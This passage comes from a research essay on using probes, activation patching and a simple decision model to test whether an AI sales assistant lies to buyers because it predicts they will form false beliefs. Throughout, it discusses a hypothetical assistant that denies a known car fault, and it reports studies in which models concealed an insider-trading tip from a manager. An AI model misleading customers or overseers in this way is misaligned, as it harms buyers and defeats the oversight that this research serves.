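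They trained this system on about 50,000 conversations and adversarial prompts and applied it to three open models with seven or eight billion weights. To change an inferred attribute, such as the user's gender, they added the average difference between users the model classified as male and those it classified as female. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the full internal state and 13% for a random direction. The advantage was smaller in the other two models.

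In Llama, the intervention also changed 37% of answers about attributes that the researchers had not targeted. An intervention on the buyer's beliefs about the gearbox might likewise make him seem richer or more trusting to the assistant, which could change its reply for that reason.

When Holmov and colleagues changed the intent that a model attributed to its user, the model's willingness to answer the same harmful request also changed. This is closer to the sales case than any story about baristas, because what the model inferred about its listener changed its reply to him.

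But the attributes they describe, which include education, interaction style, whether the user is seeking the truth, and how far he trusts AI, concern what kind of person he is and what he wants. Trust comes closest to a predicted belief, because a trusting buyer is more likely to accept a denial, but it isn't a prediction of what he will believe about the gearbox. The assistant could have learned to treat trusting buyers differently without predicting what any of them would believe.

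Holmov and colleagues also found that a belief probe's training data affects how well it works on natural conversations. Following an earlier method, they trained probes on prompts that contained an explicit cue about the user. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on prompts of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. A probe trained on sentences like "the buyer thinks the gearbox is sound" could easily fail on a buyer who only asks about a warranty.

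A model may also represent a listener's belief but make little use of it. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested small vision-language models that guided a partner towards or away from a reward. Instructions to take account of the partner's beliefs did not reliably change the models' behaviour.

### Representing what comes next

A lookahead representation is an internal state, formed in advance, that carries information about later text or events. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

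The researchers had trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using features, components that each tend to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme changed to suit "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and inserted one for "green", the line became likely to end in "green", but only if they made these changes at the line break.

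The researchers then inserted planned words into 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem's first line described the moon's gentle light, and its second line ended with "the peaceful night". When they inserted "green", the whole second line changed to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

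Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why an intervention is needed to detect planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later numbers, but the model needs no plan to write them. They count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to write a later word and also shapes the preceding words to lead up to that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar standard and contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

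Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made "an" more likely where the model had chosen the wrong article. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

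The couplets gave weaker results. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the largest model to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without any intervention, it rhymed in only about 60%. The intervention also changed words in the middle of the second line. To test whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme in both. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion weights, though it becomes more common as models grow.

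*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and finds that steering changes both the rhyme and the words leading to it. Part of the disagreement may be about how much those words must help set up the rhyme to count as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the coming rhyme was concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, more so in larger models. All of these open models are small by 2026 standards, so their limits are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

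### From a planned word to a predicted belief

A planned rhyme eventually appears in the text, so training a model to predict text rewards it for planning the rhyme, and a researcher can check the plan against the word that follows. The buyer's belief, however, may never appear in the text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where it most reduces their training errors, and that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because a model's earlier words affect how well it does later. An assistant rewarded for closing sales would be under that pressure, but it could do as well by predicting that the buyer will pay as by predicting what he will think.

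A predicted belief also depends on a reply that the assistant might never give. The guarantee test needs the model's prediction of what the listener would believe if the assistant admitted the fault, even when the assistant is about to deny it. In the poetry experiments, Haiku kept "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, so a model can represent two possible continuations before choosing one. The experiments did not test whether the model also represents how a reader would react to each continuation.

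None of the studies described here trained a probe for what a listener will believe after the model's upcoming reply. Thormann leaves open whether models represent how their own outputs affect other people's beliefs. He would check whether his proposed target, a state that represents the listener acquiring a false belief, is active at the last token of a deceptive answer.

By the time it reaches that token, however, the model has already written its denial and can infer the buyer's belief the way Mistral inferred Noor's. A state formed there also can't have caused the words before it. To find a prediction that could have caused the "No", the researcher would have to probe the last token before the reply begins. She would also have to stop the model from writing out its reasoning first, or probe it before it does. Otherwise the probe might only detect a sentence in that reasoning, such as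 "he'll think it's fine".

### Scenarios for a predicted-belief probe

In an ordinary sale, four things tend to occur together: the assistant denies a fault, the fault is real, the buyer didn't suspect it beforehand, and he ends up thinking the car is sound. A probe trained on such sales could learn any of the four, so the researcher needs scenarios in which they vary independently. She could begin with four buyers who will decide tomorrow whether to buy the car, and describe each one to the assistant in the prompt.

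| Buyer | Belief about the gearbox tomorrow, after a denial | Belief tomorrow, after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the assistant's word | Sound | Faulty |
| Will trust a mechanic's report, due tonight, that calls it faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Will trust a mechanic's report, due tonight, that calls it sound | Sound | Sound |
| Has heard that the assistant gets such answers backwards | Faulty | Sound |

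Each of the four kinds of buyer could start out thinking the gearbox was sound or faulty, and the inspection notes could say either, which makes sixteen kinds of scenario. The researcher would train one probe to detect what the buyer would believe after a denial and another to detect what the buyer would believe after an admission. She would also vary the dealership's instructions so that, with every kind of buyer, the assistant sometimes denied the fault and sometimes admitted it. If it denied the fault only to buyers who would believe the denial, the denial probe might be detecting the assistant's plan to say "No" rather than the buyer's belief.

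If every buyer who ends up unpersuaded has a mechanic, the probe may learn to detect mentions of a mechanic instead of the buyer's belief. The researcher should therefore give each outcome several causes, such as a warning from a friend or a recall notice, and test the probe on causes that were not in its training data. She could also train a simple classifier on the words of the prompt alone. If the classifier predicted the buyer's belief on the new causes as well as the probe did, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model had inferred the belief.

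The labels in the table are the beliefs a sensible reader would expect each buyer to form, but the assistant may expect different ones, particularly from the buyer who believes the opposite of what it says. Holmov and colleagues faced a similar problem and used the model's own answers about its user as labels. The researcher could do the same by asking the assistant, in a separate run, what each buyer would think after each reply.

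Its answer there might still differ from the prediction it uses while talking to the buyer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a simpler case, an agent's beliefs about a key, a door and its own position on a grid. It compares probe readings taken at each decision with what the model reports when asked, and analyses the two separately because the reports come from separate runs. For the sales assistant, the most useful scenarios for a first probe would be those where its stated prediction agrees with the table.

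The most informative test cases are the ones where the buyer's belief is about to change. For example, a buyer may suspect that the gearbox is faulty but be ready to accept whatever the assistant tells him. A probe that had learned his current belief would give "faulty" for both replies, while a working pair of predicted-belief probes would give "sound" for a denial and "faulty" for an admission. If both probes gave "faulty", the assistant might still be predicting his belief in a form the probes could not detect. It might also not predict his belief until something depended on it, so the researcher should use sales that depend on what the buyer thinks of the gearbox.

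## How to ablate and patch a predicted belief

If the denial and admission probes work on new scenarios, the researcher can test whether the assistant uses the predictions they detect. She runs the assistant on two prompts that differ in whether a denial would fool the buyer. She then copies the predictions from one run into the other and measures how much the assistant's preference for "No" changes.

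### A persuadable buyer and an informed one

Both prompts contain the inspection notes and end with the buyer asking whether the car has any problems. In one, the workshop has shown the notes only to another buyer, so this buyer is persuadable. In the other, the workshop has shown them only to this buyer, so he is informed and won't believe a denial. The prompts differ by one word. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each internal state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

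Some earlier studies instead added random noise to the key words of a single prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. The layers that seemed most important for recalling facts looked two to five times as important with noise as with a swap of names. They suspect noise puts a model into states it would not normally reach, and recommend matched swaps.

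*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a pair of prompts much like the ones about the two buyers. A trading system called Alpha has traded on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. In one prompt Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Even when the answer could not affect the trade's profits, the preference for concealment was higher if Amy hadn't seen the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B.

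The effects behind these averages depended heavily on how the question was asked. They were 59 and 25 points when "Yes" was the admission, but only 8 points and 1 point when "No" was. The researcher should therefore ask about the car both ways, for example "Does it have any problems?" and "Is it free of problems?" Shkolnikov changed only the prompts in this experiment, so the models may just have reacted to the wording.

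### Three runs

The researcher will alter the persuadable buyer's run, called the base, using a replacement state from the informed buyer's run, called the source.

1. She runs the source prompt, stores its activations and records the preference gap.
2. She runs the base prompt unaltered and records its gap.
3. She runs the base prompt again, but overwrites the chosen state with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and she records the gap a third time.

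The preference gap is

gap = log P(denial) − log P(admission),

so a positive gap means that the denial is more probable. P(denial) is the probability of the whole sentence "No, there are no problems with it", which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Shkolnikov also includes the token that ends the reply, so that the score is for a complete reply and not for the opening of a longer one. Longer sentences still tend to have lower probabilities, so changes in the gap mean more than its size in any one run.

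The researcher computes the gap from the model's probabilities, before the software samples a reply. Counting lies among the sampled replies would miss many changes in the model's preferences. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models answered questions about an equipment log under sampling settings that discarded unlikely answers. Those settings made the false answer impossible in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma and 449 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, an intervention could have shifted the models' preferences without changing any reply.

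She also has to choose which state to overwrite. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token in a late layer would almost certainly change the reply, because that state already contains the choice between "Yes" and "No". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that a late component has already received everything the earlier layers computed from the source prompt, so copying it alone can reproduce the source run's behaviour. They advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at each layer, then moving to smaller ones. Here the smaller piece is the part of the state along the probes' directions, in layers before the model has computed its answer.

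### Ways to alter the state

Let h be the chosen state in the base run, hₛ the matching state in the source run, and h′ the state that replaces h. Let μ be the average state over a reference set of prompts, and v a direction of length 1, such as a probe's direction. The columns of the matrix R are several such directions, all perpendicular to one another.

| Intervention | Replacement state h′ | What it tests |
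|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | μ | Whether the reply needs the particular content of this state |
| Resample ablation | The state from a randomly chosen prompt | The same, using a state that the model really produces |
| Removing a direction | h − (v · h)v | Whether the reply needs the information along v |
| Steering | h + αv | Whether adding an amount α of the property changes the reply |
| Patching within a subspace | h + RRᵀ(hₛ − h) | Whether the other buyer's value for this information changes the reply |

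*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a practical survey from 2026, describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary. Patching tests whether putting different content in the same place changes what the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations, because a state carries many pieces of information and ablation disrupts them all. Before the assistant replies, its state might carry the language, topic and tone of the buyer's question as well as his predicted belief. Patching from a matched prompt changes mainly what differs between the two prompts.

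Mean ablation also doesn't delete a prediction. If half the buyers in the reference set are persuadable and half are informed, the average state lies midway between the two groups' average states and may represent "he might believe me". An assistant with that prediction could still have a reason to say "No". Removing a direction has a similar problem because it sets the value along v to zero, which may be unusual. Setting it to the average value, v · μ, is often safer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference set, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

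Ablation may also have no effect because later layers compensate for the missing information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components changes the output, but ablating any one of them does not.

To steer, the researcher has to choose α, and a large value can push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Patching with a single direction is equivalent to steering by α = v · (hₛ − h), the difference between the activations for the two buyers along that direction, so the researcher doesn't have to guess α. To change both predictions together, the researcher can build R from the directions of the denial and admission probes.

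This kind of patching grew out of interchange interventions, which researchers developed in 2020 and 2021 to test whether a network implements a hypothesised algorithm, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recounts. They ran the network on two inputs, swapped an internal state and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) added distributed alignment search, which learns R instead of having researchers choose it by hand. The method adjusts R until swapping that part of the state has the expected effect as often as possible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that also learns the number of directions.

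For the sales assistant, if the researcher learned R by looking for swaps that turn "No" into "Yes", she could find any part of the state that influences the reply, such as a general tendency to agree. She should instead learn R from questions about what the buyer will believe, and only then test whether swapping it changes the reply. Even then, a subspace patch can act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

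All of these interventions affect every later part of the network that reads the altered state. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced, alters what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. For an input x, the result is

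G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The output of f₀ appears twice, once as an input to f₁ and once on its way straight to the end. Ordinary patching replaces both with f₀(xₛ), the layer's output for the source prompt. Patching only the path through f₁ gives

f₁(f₀(xₛ) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The predicted belief might influence both whether the assistant answers "Yes" or "No" and how polite its reply is. If the researcher had found a component that makes the choice between "Yes" and "No", she could alter the prediction only in that component's input.

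### The normalised effect

Suppose the gap is 2.2 in the base run, which makes the denial about nine times as probable as the admission. In the source run it is −1.0, and in the patched run it is 0.6. The normalised effect is

(patched − base) / (source − base) = (0.6 − 2.2) / (−1.0 − 2.2) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means that the patch didn't move the gap, and 1 means that it moved the gap as far as changing the prompt did. Here, copying the predicted belief moved the gap half that far. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

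The normalised effect depends on the scale. If the researcher rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, the denial has a probability of 90% in the base run, 27% in the source run and 65% in the patched run, and the normalised effect is 0.40. Heimersheim and Nanda, like Zhang and Nanda, prefer the logarithmic difference. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which moves the logarithmic difference by a fairly steady amount. The same addition might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

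The logarithmic difference can also be misleading, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. A patch that merely damaged the assistant, leaving both replies equally probable, would produce a gap of 0 and a normalised effect of 0.69, which is higher than the effect of the patch in the example. The researcher should therefore check that the admission became more probable, not only that the denial became less probable. Shkolnikov also records the combined probability of the two replies. A sharp fall in it would suggest that the model was about to write something else.

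One pair of prompts is not enough, and the ratio is unstable for pairs whose source and base gaps are nearly equal. A simple remedy is to average each difference over all the pairs before dividing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the set of prompts and interventions behind an average as part of what the experiment measures, so the researcher should report which buyers, cars and causes of belief she included. She should also check individual pairs, because opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. The average would then show no effect even if the state mattered in every sale.

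### Direct and indirect effects

The fall from 2.2 to −1.0 is the total effect of telling the assistant that this buyer has seen the notes. Only part of that effect may pass through the predicted belief, since the assistant may also have a habit of admitting faults to anyone who has seen the paperwork.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl defines the direct and indirect parts of an effect using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, which also affects their disease. The drug's indirect effect is the change in the disease when a patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Its direct effect is the change when he takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it.

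Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value for "man", a method called activation patching. Unlike doctors testing the drug on a patient, researchers can run the same model with and without the intervention as often as they like.

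In the car example, the indirect effect is 0.6 − 2.2 = −1.6. To find the direct effect, the researcher runs the informed buyer's prompt but inserts the prediction from the persuadable buyer's run. If the gap is then 1.4, the direct effect is 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8. The two effects sum to −2.4, but the total effect is −3.2. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems but need not in others. Here, changing the wording and the prediction together lowers the gap by more than the sum of the reductions from changing each alone.

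The second patch also raises the gap in the informed buyer's run from −1.0 to 1.4, which is 0.75 of the way to the base value. The first patch had an effect of only 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Copying the informed buyer's state into the persuadable buyer's run tests whether the original prediction was necessary to maintain the denial, while copying the other way tests whether that prediction is sufficient to restore the denial.

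### When a false belief removes the reason to lie

A researcher might expect the assistant to lie more if she steers it towards "the buyer will believe something false". It could lie less. Let b(No) be the assistant's predicted probability that the buyer will think the gearbox is sound after a denial, and b(Yes) the same probability after an admission. If the assistant says "No" in order to mislead him, what counts is the difference that the denial makes:

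D = b(No) − b(Yes).

| Intervention on the predictions | b(No) | b(Yes) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| He will think it is sound after either reply | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| He will think it is faulty after either reply | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A denial will certainly convince him | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The second row is the guarantee test inside the model, and it leaves the assistant no reason to lie. The third row shows what a patch from the informed buyer should produce, since he won't believe a denial. Pushing the predictions towards either "sound" or "faulty" can therefore make the assistant more honest. A general "false belief" direction might raise b(No), b(Yes) or both, so the researcher can't say which way the gap should move until she has measured the two predictions separately.

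The assistant might instead represent only D, as something like "he will believe what I tell him". Shkolnikov devised a question that comes close to measuring D. The models chose between three sentences, which said the report could substantially, somewhat or not at all change what Amy concluded, and which he scored 1, 0.5 and 0. In some prompts Amy would never read the report, which makes D zero without changing what she knows. The experiment did not establish that a predicted change in Amy's belief produced the earlier effects. The first run failed its checks, and in the second the models did not distinguish Amy's partial knowledge as intended.

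### Checking what the patch changed

The gap is informative only if the patch altered the predicted belief and little else. For a patch from the informed buyer into the persuadable buyer's run, the researcher would look for these results:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ask what the buyer will think if he hears that the car is fine | The answer changes from "sound" to "faulty" |
| Ask what the inspection notes say about the gearbox | The answer is still "faulty" |
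| Make a change of the same size in random directions | The gap stays near 2.2 |
| Give the assistant unrelated tasks, such as adding up a bill | Its accuracy stays the same |

Shkolnikov asked the models check questions like the first two separately, and restored the same stored state before each question so that no answer could affect another. When the models' answers about how concealment would affect profits fell below the standard, he still reported the effects of changing the profit rules but did not treat them as evidence about profit.

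Asking a patched model about the buyer is harder, because the question adds new tokens after the altered one. The model could use the prompt to compute the buyer's belief again while processing them. The researcher should therefore apply the patch at the new tokens too, and check whether a probe's reading changes in later layers. If the model's reply changed but neither its answer about the buyer nor the probe's reading did, she may have altered something other than the predicted belief.

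The question about the notes guards against a patch that turns "No" into an honest mistake, and a truth probe can supplement it.

A subspace patch along random directions usually makes only a tiny change, because two similar prompts differ little along most directions. The researcher therefore has to scale it up to match the size of the real patch. Even then it is a weak control, because many random directions will have no effect if the model doesn't use them. A harder control is a direction for something else about the buyer, such as how satisfied he sounds. Another is a source prompt with different wording but the same predicted belief, such as one where the workshop has shown this buyer the notes on a different car. Patching from that prompt should not change the gap.

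A patch may change much of what the assistant infers about its customer, as the edits by Holmov and colleagues to inferred user attributes did, without affecting its arithmetic. The unrelated tasks should therefore include questions about the buyer's budget, mood and trust in the dealership. The researcher should fix the pass mark for every check before she sees the replies. Otherwise, she could keep adjusting the layer and strength of the intervention until the gap changed.

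## Which results would confirm intent and which would count against it

Before running the experiment, the researcher should write down how far each intervention would move the gap if the assistant misleads buyers because it predicts they will form a false belief, and how far if it does so for some other reason. These predictions require a model of how the assistant decides. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

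### A small decision model

Suppose the assistant places a value g on the buyer falsely believing that the gearbox is sound, and saying something false costs it h. A denial is then worth g × b(No) − h. An admission is worth g × b(Yes), because the buyer might end up with the false belief even after hearing the truth. If the preference gap is the difference between these two values, then

gap = g × b(No) − h − g × b(Yes) = gD − h.

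As before, D is b(No) − b(Yes), which is how much more likely the false belief is after a denial than after an admission. With g = 4 and h = 1, the gap depends on the buyer.

| Buyer | b(No) | b(Yes) | D | Gap | Chance of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Informed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Distrustful | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −4.2 | 1% |

The distrustful buyer has heard that the assistant gets such answers backwards, so admitting that the gearbox is faulty would convince him it is sound. An assistant that wants to mislead him therefore tells the truth. An honest assistant would do the same, so the transcript alone doesn't reveal any intent to mislead. But the gap of −4.2 is well below the −1 that the penalty for lying produces by itself.

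A transcript can also look innocent because the penalty on lying has increased. If further training raised h from 1 to 5, the gap for the persuadable buyer would be −1.8, and the assistant would usually admit the fault to him. The gap would still be 3.2 higher for him than for the informed buyer, as it was before the training. So the researcher should check both whether the assistant lies and how steeply the gap rises with D, which is an estimate of g.

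An intervention can bring D to zero by guaranteeing the false belief, by ruling it out, or by replacing the predictions with averages. The last of these depends on which buyers go into the average. Take the four buyers from the probe scenarios: one takes the assistant's word, one takes it backwards, and two will trust a mechanic whatever it says. Across all four, b(No) and b(Yes) both average 0.5, so D is 0 and the gap falls to −1. If the average covers only persuadable and informed buyers, b(No) is 0.5 but b(Yes) is still 0.1. D is then 0.4 and the gap is 0.6, so the assistant still prefers to lie. A researcher who only looked at its most likely reply would see no change and might conclude that the prediction didn't matter. (This assumes that averaging the internal states also averages the predictions, which may not be true in a real network.)

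### Results that would confirm it

If the assistant misleads buyers because of what they will believe, the gap should rise with D. The illustration shows it rising in a straight line, but only the order needs to match. "He will think it is sound after either reply" and "he will think it is faulty after either reply" should produce similar gaps, since D is zero in both cases. A state that pushed the assistant towards "No" whenever it represented "sound" would instead move the gap in opposite directions in these two cases.

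The researcher should also be able to make the assistant lie. In the informed buyer's run, the gap is −1 and the assistant usually admits the fault. If the researcher inserts the predictions from the persuadable buyer's run, D becomes 0.8 and the gap should rise to 2.2. The assistant would then usually deny the fault to a buyer who, according to its prompt, has read about it. A learned response to the wording of the prompt would not explain this change, because the wording is the same in both cases.

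For the third result, suppose the assistant's goal changes to making sure buyers know the car's condition. The false belief then has a negative value, say g = −4, and the effect of D reverses.

| Goal | D = 0.8 | D = 0 | D = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead the buyer (g = 4) | 2.2 | −1 | −4.2 |
| No interest in his belief (g = 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inform the buyer (g = −4) | −4.2 | −1 | 2.2 |

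When the assistant's goal is to inform the distrustful buyer, it denies the fault because he will disbelieve the denial and reach the truth. The same prediction that made the assistant more likely to lie under one goal makes it less likely to lie under the other.

This reversal tests Thormann's requirement that g-beliefs and g-desires can combine flexibly. A system can meet this requirement in a very narrow domain. Thormann imagines an AI that has learned to play a single game and has states that track whether a move will make its opponent believe something. If the AI makes the move exactly when that belief would improve its chances of winning, it can deceive strategically, though only about the game.

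The new goal has to be about what the buyer believes. An instruction such as "never say anything false" would raise h instead of reversing g. Every gap would then fall by the same amount, so the gap would still rise with D. If the researcher has found a state that seems to carry the goal itself, she could alter that state instead of the prompt.

Shkolnikov tried something similar with prompts. He told Alpha, the trading system, that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns. Under some rules, concealing the secret tip preserved the profits from the trade, and under others it forfeited them. A system pursuing returns should conceal more when concealment preserves the profits and less when it forfeits them. When "Yes" was the admission, the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points if concealment preserved the profits and by 3 points if it forfeited them.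 The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. The effect was smaller when concealment forfeited the profits, but it did not reverse. The mention of returns seems to have made concealment more likely regardless of what it achieved.

Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because the models did not reliably report how concealment would affect the profits. A model that misunderstood the rules could have failed to reverse even if it was pursuing profit. The profits also depended on what the report said, not on what Amy believed after reading it, so even a clear reversal would have shown only that the models were pursuing profit.

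### What the rival explanations predict

Three other explanations could account for some of these results. The deception may be conditioned, meaning that the assistant predicts what the buyer will believe but doesn't use the prediction in its reply. The state the researcher altered may affect how truthful all of the assistant's answers are, whoever is listening. Or the intervention may have damaged the assistant.

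The table assumes the most misleading kind of honesty switch, one that happens to be set to "dishonest" whenever a lie would work. A probe for D could easily pick up this switch.

| Intervention | Conditioned deception | Honesty switch | General damage | Belief-driven misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable buyer: change D from 0.8 to 0 | Gap stays at 2.2 | Gap falls | Gap moves towards 0 | Gap falls to −1 |
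| Persuadable buyer: change D from 0.8 to −0.8 | Gap stays at 2.2 | Gap falls | Gap moves towards 0 | Gap falls to −4.2 |
| Informed buyer: change D from 0 to 0.8 | Gap stays at −1 | Gap rises | Gap moves towards 0 | Gap rises to 2.2 |
| Informed buyer, goal of informing him: change D from 0 to 0.8 | No change | Gap rises | Gap moves towards 0 | Gap falls from −1 to −4.2 |
| Apply the honest run's state while the assistant writes a wrong option for a quiz | No change | It tends to write the right answer instead | Both become about equally likely | No change |
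| Apply the same state while it adds up a bill | No change | No change | More mistakes | No change |

In either run, damage can look like an effect of the prediction because it moves both buyers' gaps towards 0. The researcher should check whether the gap changes sign, since damage that makes both replies equally likely would not take it past 0. Real damage may affect the replies less evenly, so the table also includes the bill.

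An honesty switch is harder to rule out because it also moves the gap in the expected direction in each of the first three rows. Reversing the goal separates the two explanations, and so does the quiz, where the assistant writes a wrong option that will mislead nobody. A switch would affect the wrong option as much as the lie about the gearbox, but a prediction about a buyer's belief should not affect the wrong option.

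The researcher could also borrow a comparison from Shkolnikov's stock-trading example, in which a model might deny a trade that it made or admit to one that it didn't make. Both answers are false, but only the denial protects the profits. Similarly, the researcher could ask the sales assistant about a car with no faults. If an intervention makes the assistant more likely both to deny real faults and to invent them, the researcher has probably found something that affects truthfulness in general.

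### Small effects and no effect

If the predictions change and the gap stays at 2.2, the result counts against the claim that the assistant lied because it predicted the buyer's false belief. The decision model can be used to estimate how strongly. Suppose the researcher changes D from 0.8 to 0, and the gap falls by 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.2. The true fall is then probably no more than 0.3, so g is probably no more than 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.4. If so, with h = 1, a lie would not be worthwhile even if the buyer were certain to believe it, and something else must have produced the original gap. This reasoning assumes that no other state carries the same prediction, which later sections examine.

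A partial effect is harder to interpret. In the patching example, the gap fell from 2.2 to 0.6, but the decision model predicts −1 if the patch changes the prediction completely. The patch may have changed the prediction only halfway, to a D of 0.4. Or the change may have been complete, and the assistant may have another reason for saying "No", such as an instruction from the dealership. That reason would then add 1.6 to the gap. Asking the patched assistant what the buyer would think after each reply should help distinguish these explanations. If it now expects him to reject a denial completely, a second reason is more likely.

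The size of g also affects what the researcher can claim. If g is 2 and an instruction supplies the other 1.6, the false belief contributed to the lie, but the assistant would have preferred to lie even without it. If g is 4 and there is no instruction, the assistant would not have preferred to lie without the false belief.

### Rats, levers and habits

Psychologists have long used two similar tests to find out whether an animal acts to bring about an outcome or out of habit. According to *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the current value of its outcome and the causal link between the action and that outcome.

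*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiments. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then starts getting the same food whether or not it presses. If it presses less, it was pressing because pressing produced food. In outcome devaluation, an animal learns two actions that produce different foods, then eats one of them until it is full. If it was acting for the food's value, it should now favour the action that produces the other food. In the decision model, degradation changes D and devaluation changes g.

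The match with D is close. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) measured contingency as the probability of a reward after a response minus its probability without one. Students pressed keys to earn points. During training, a press earned a reward with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none, so the contingency was 0.6. In the test, the probability after a press stayed the same, but doing nothing now earned a reward with probability 0.9, so the contingency was −0.3. In the first experiment, the students slowed from about 0.9 presses a second to fewer than 0.4, even on a key they had practised in 24 two-minute blocks, compared with 6 for another key.

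Pressing was rewarded as much as before, but the students pressed less because not pressing had become more rewarding. Guaranteeing the buyer's false belief works the same way. It leaves b(No) at 0.9 but raises b(Yes) to 0.9, so lying no longer has an advantage.

The animal experiments also include checks that the researcher needs. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats ate one food freely for an hour and then chose between two actions. Neither action produced food, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. The experimenters then offered both foods again to see whether the rats had lost interest in the one they had been eating. The equivalent check for the sales assistant is to ask it what the buyer will think, because an intervention that leaves this prediction unchanged can't show whether the prediction affects the reply.

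Skipping that check in individual cases can make a goal look like a habit. Some earlier experimenters had people eat a food until they were full, and most kept pressing the key that earned it. The experimenters concluded that their task created habits quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome cost the participants something, and the apparent habits became much rarer. In both their data and the earlier data, people were more likely to keep pressing if devaluation had worked less well on them.

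The average change in how much people liked the food did not show this. The researcher should likewise check the assistant's prediction separately for each pair of prompts. If the gap stays the same only in pairs where the prediction also stayed the same, the result provides little evidence about habit.

But a rat can pass both tests without knowing anything about minds, because it acts to get food. The assistant might similarly be acting to make a sale.

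### Predicting the purchase

Suppose the assistant predicts whether the buyer will buy the car directly from the messages, without predicting what he will believe. It has learned that customers who hear that a car has no problems usually buy it, and that those who have seen a bad inspection report usually don't. If a denial changes the predicted probability of a purchase by S, the assistant's preference gap is gS − h, where g is now the value of a sale.

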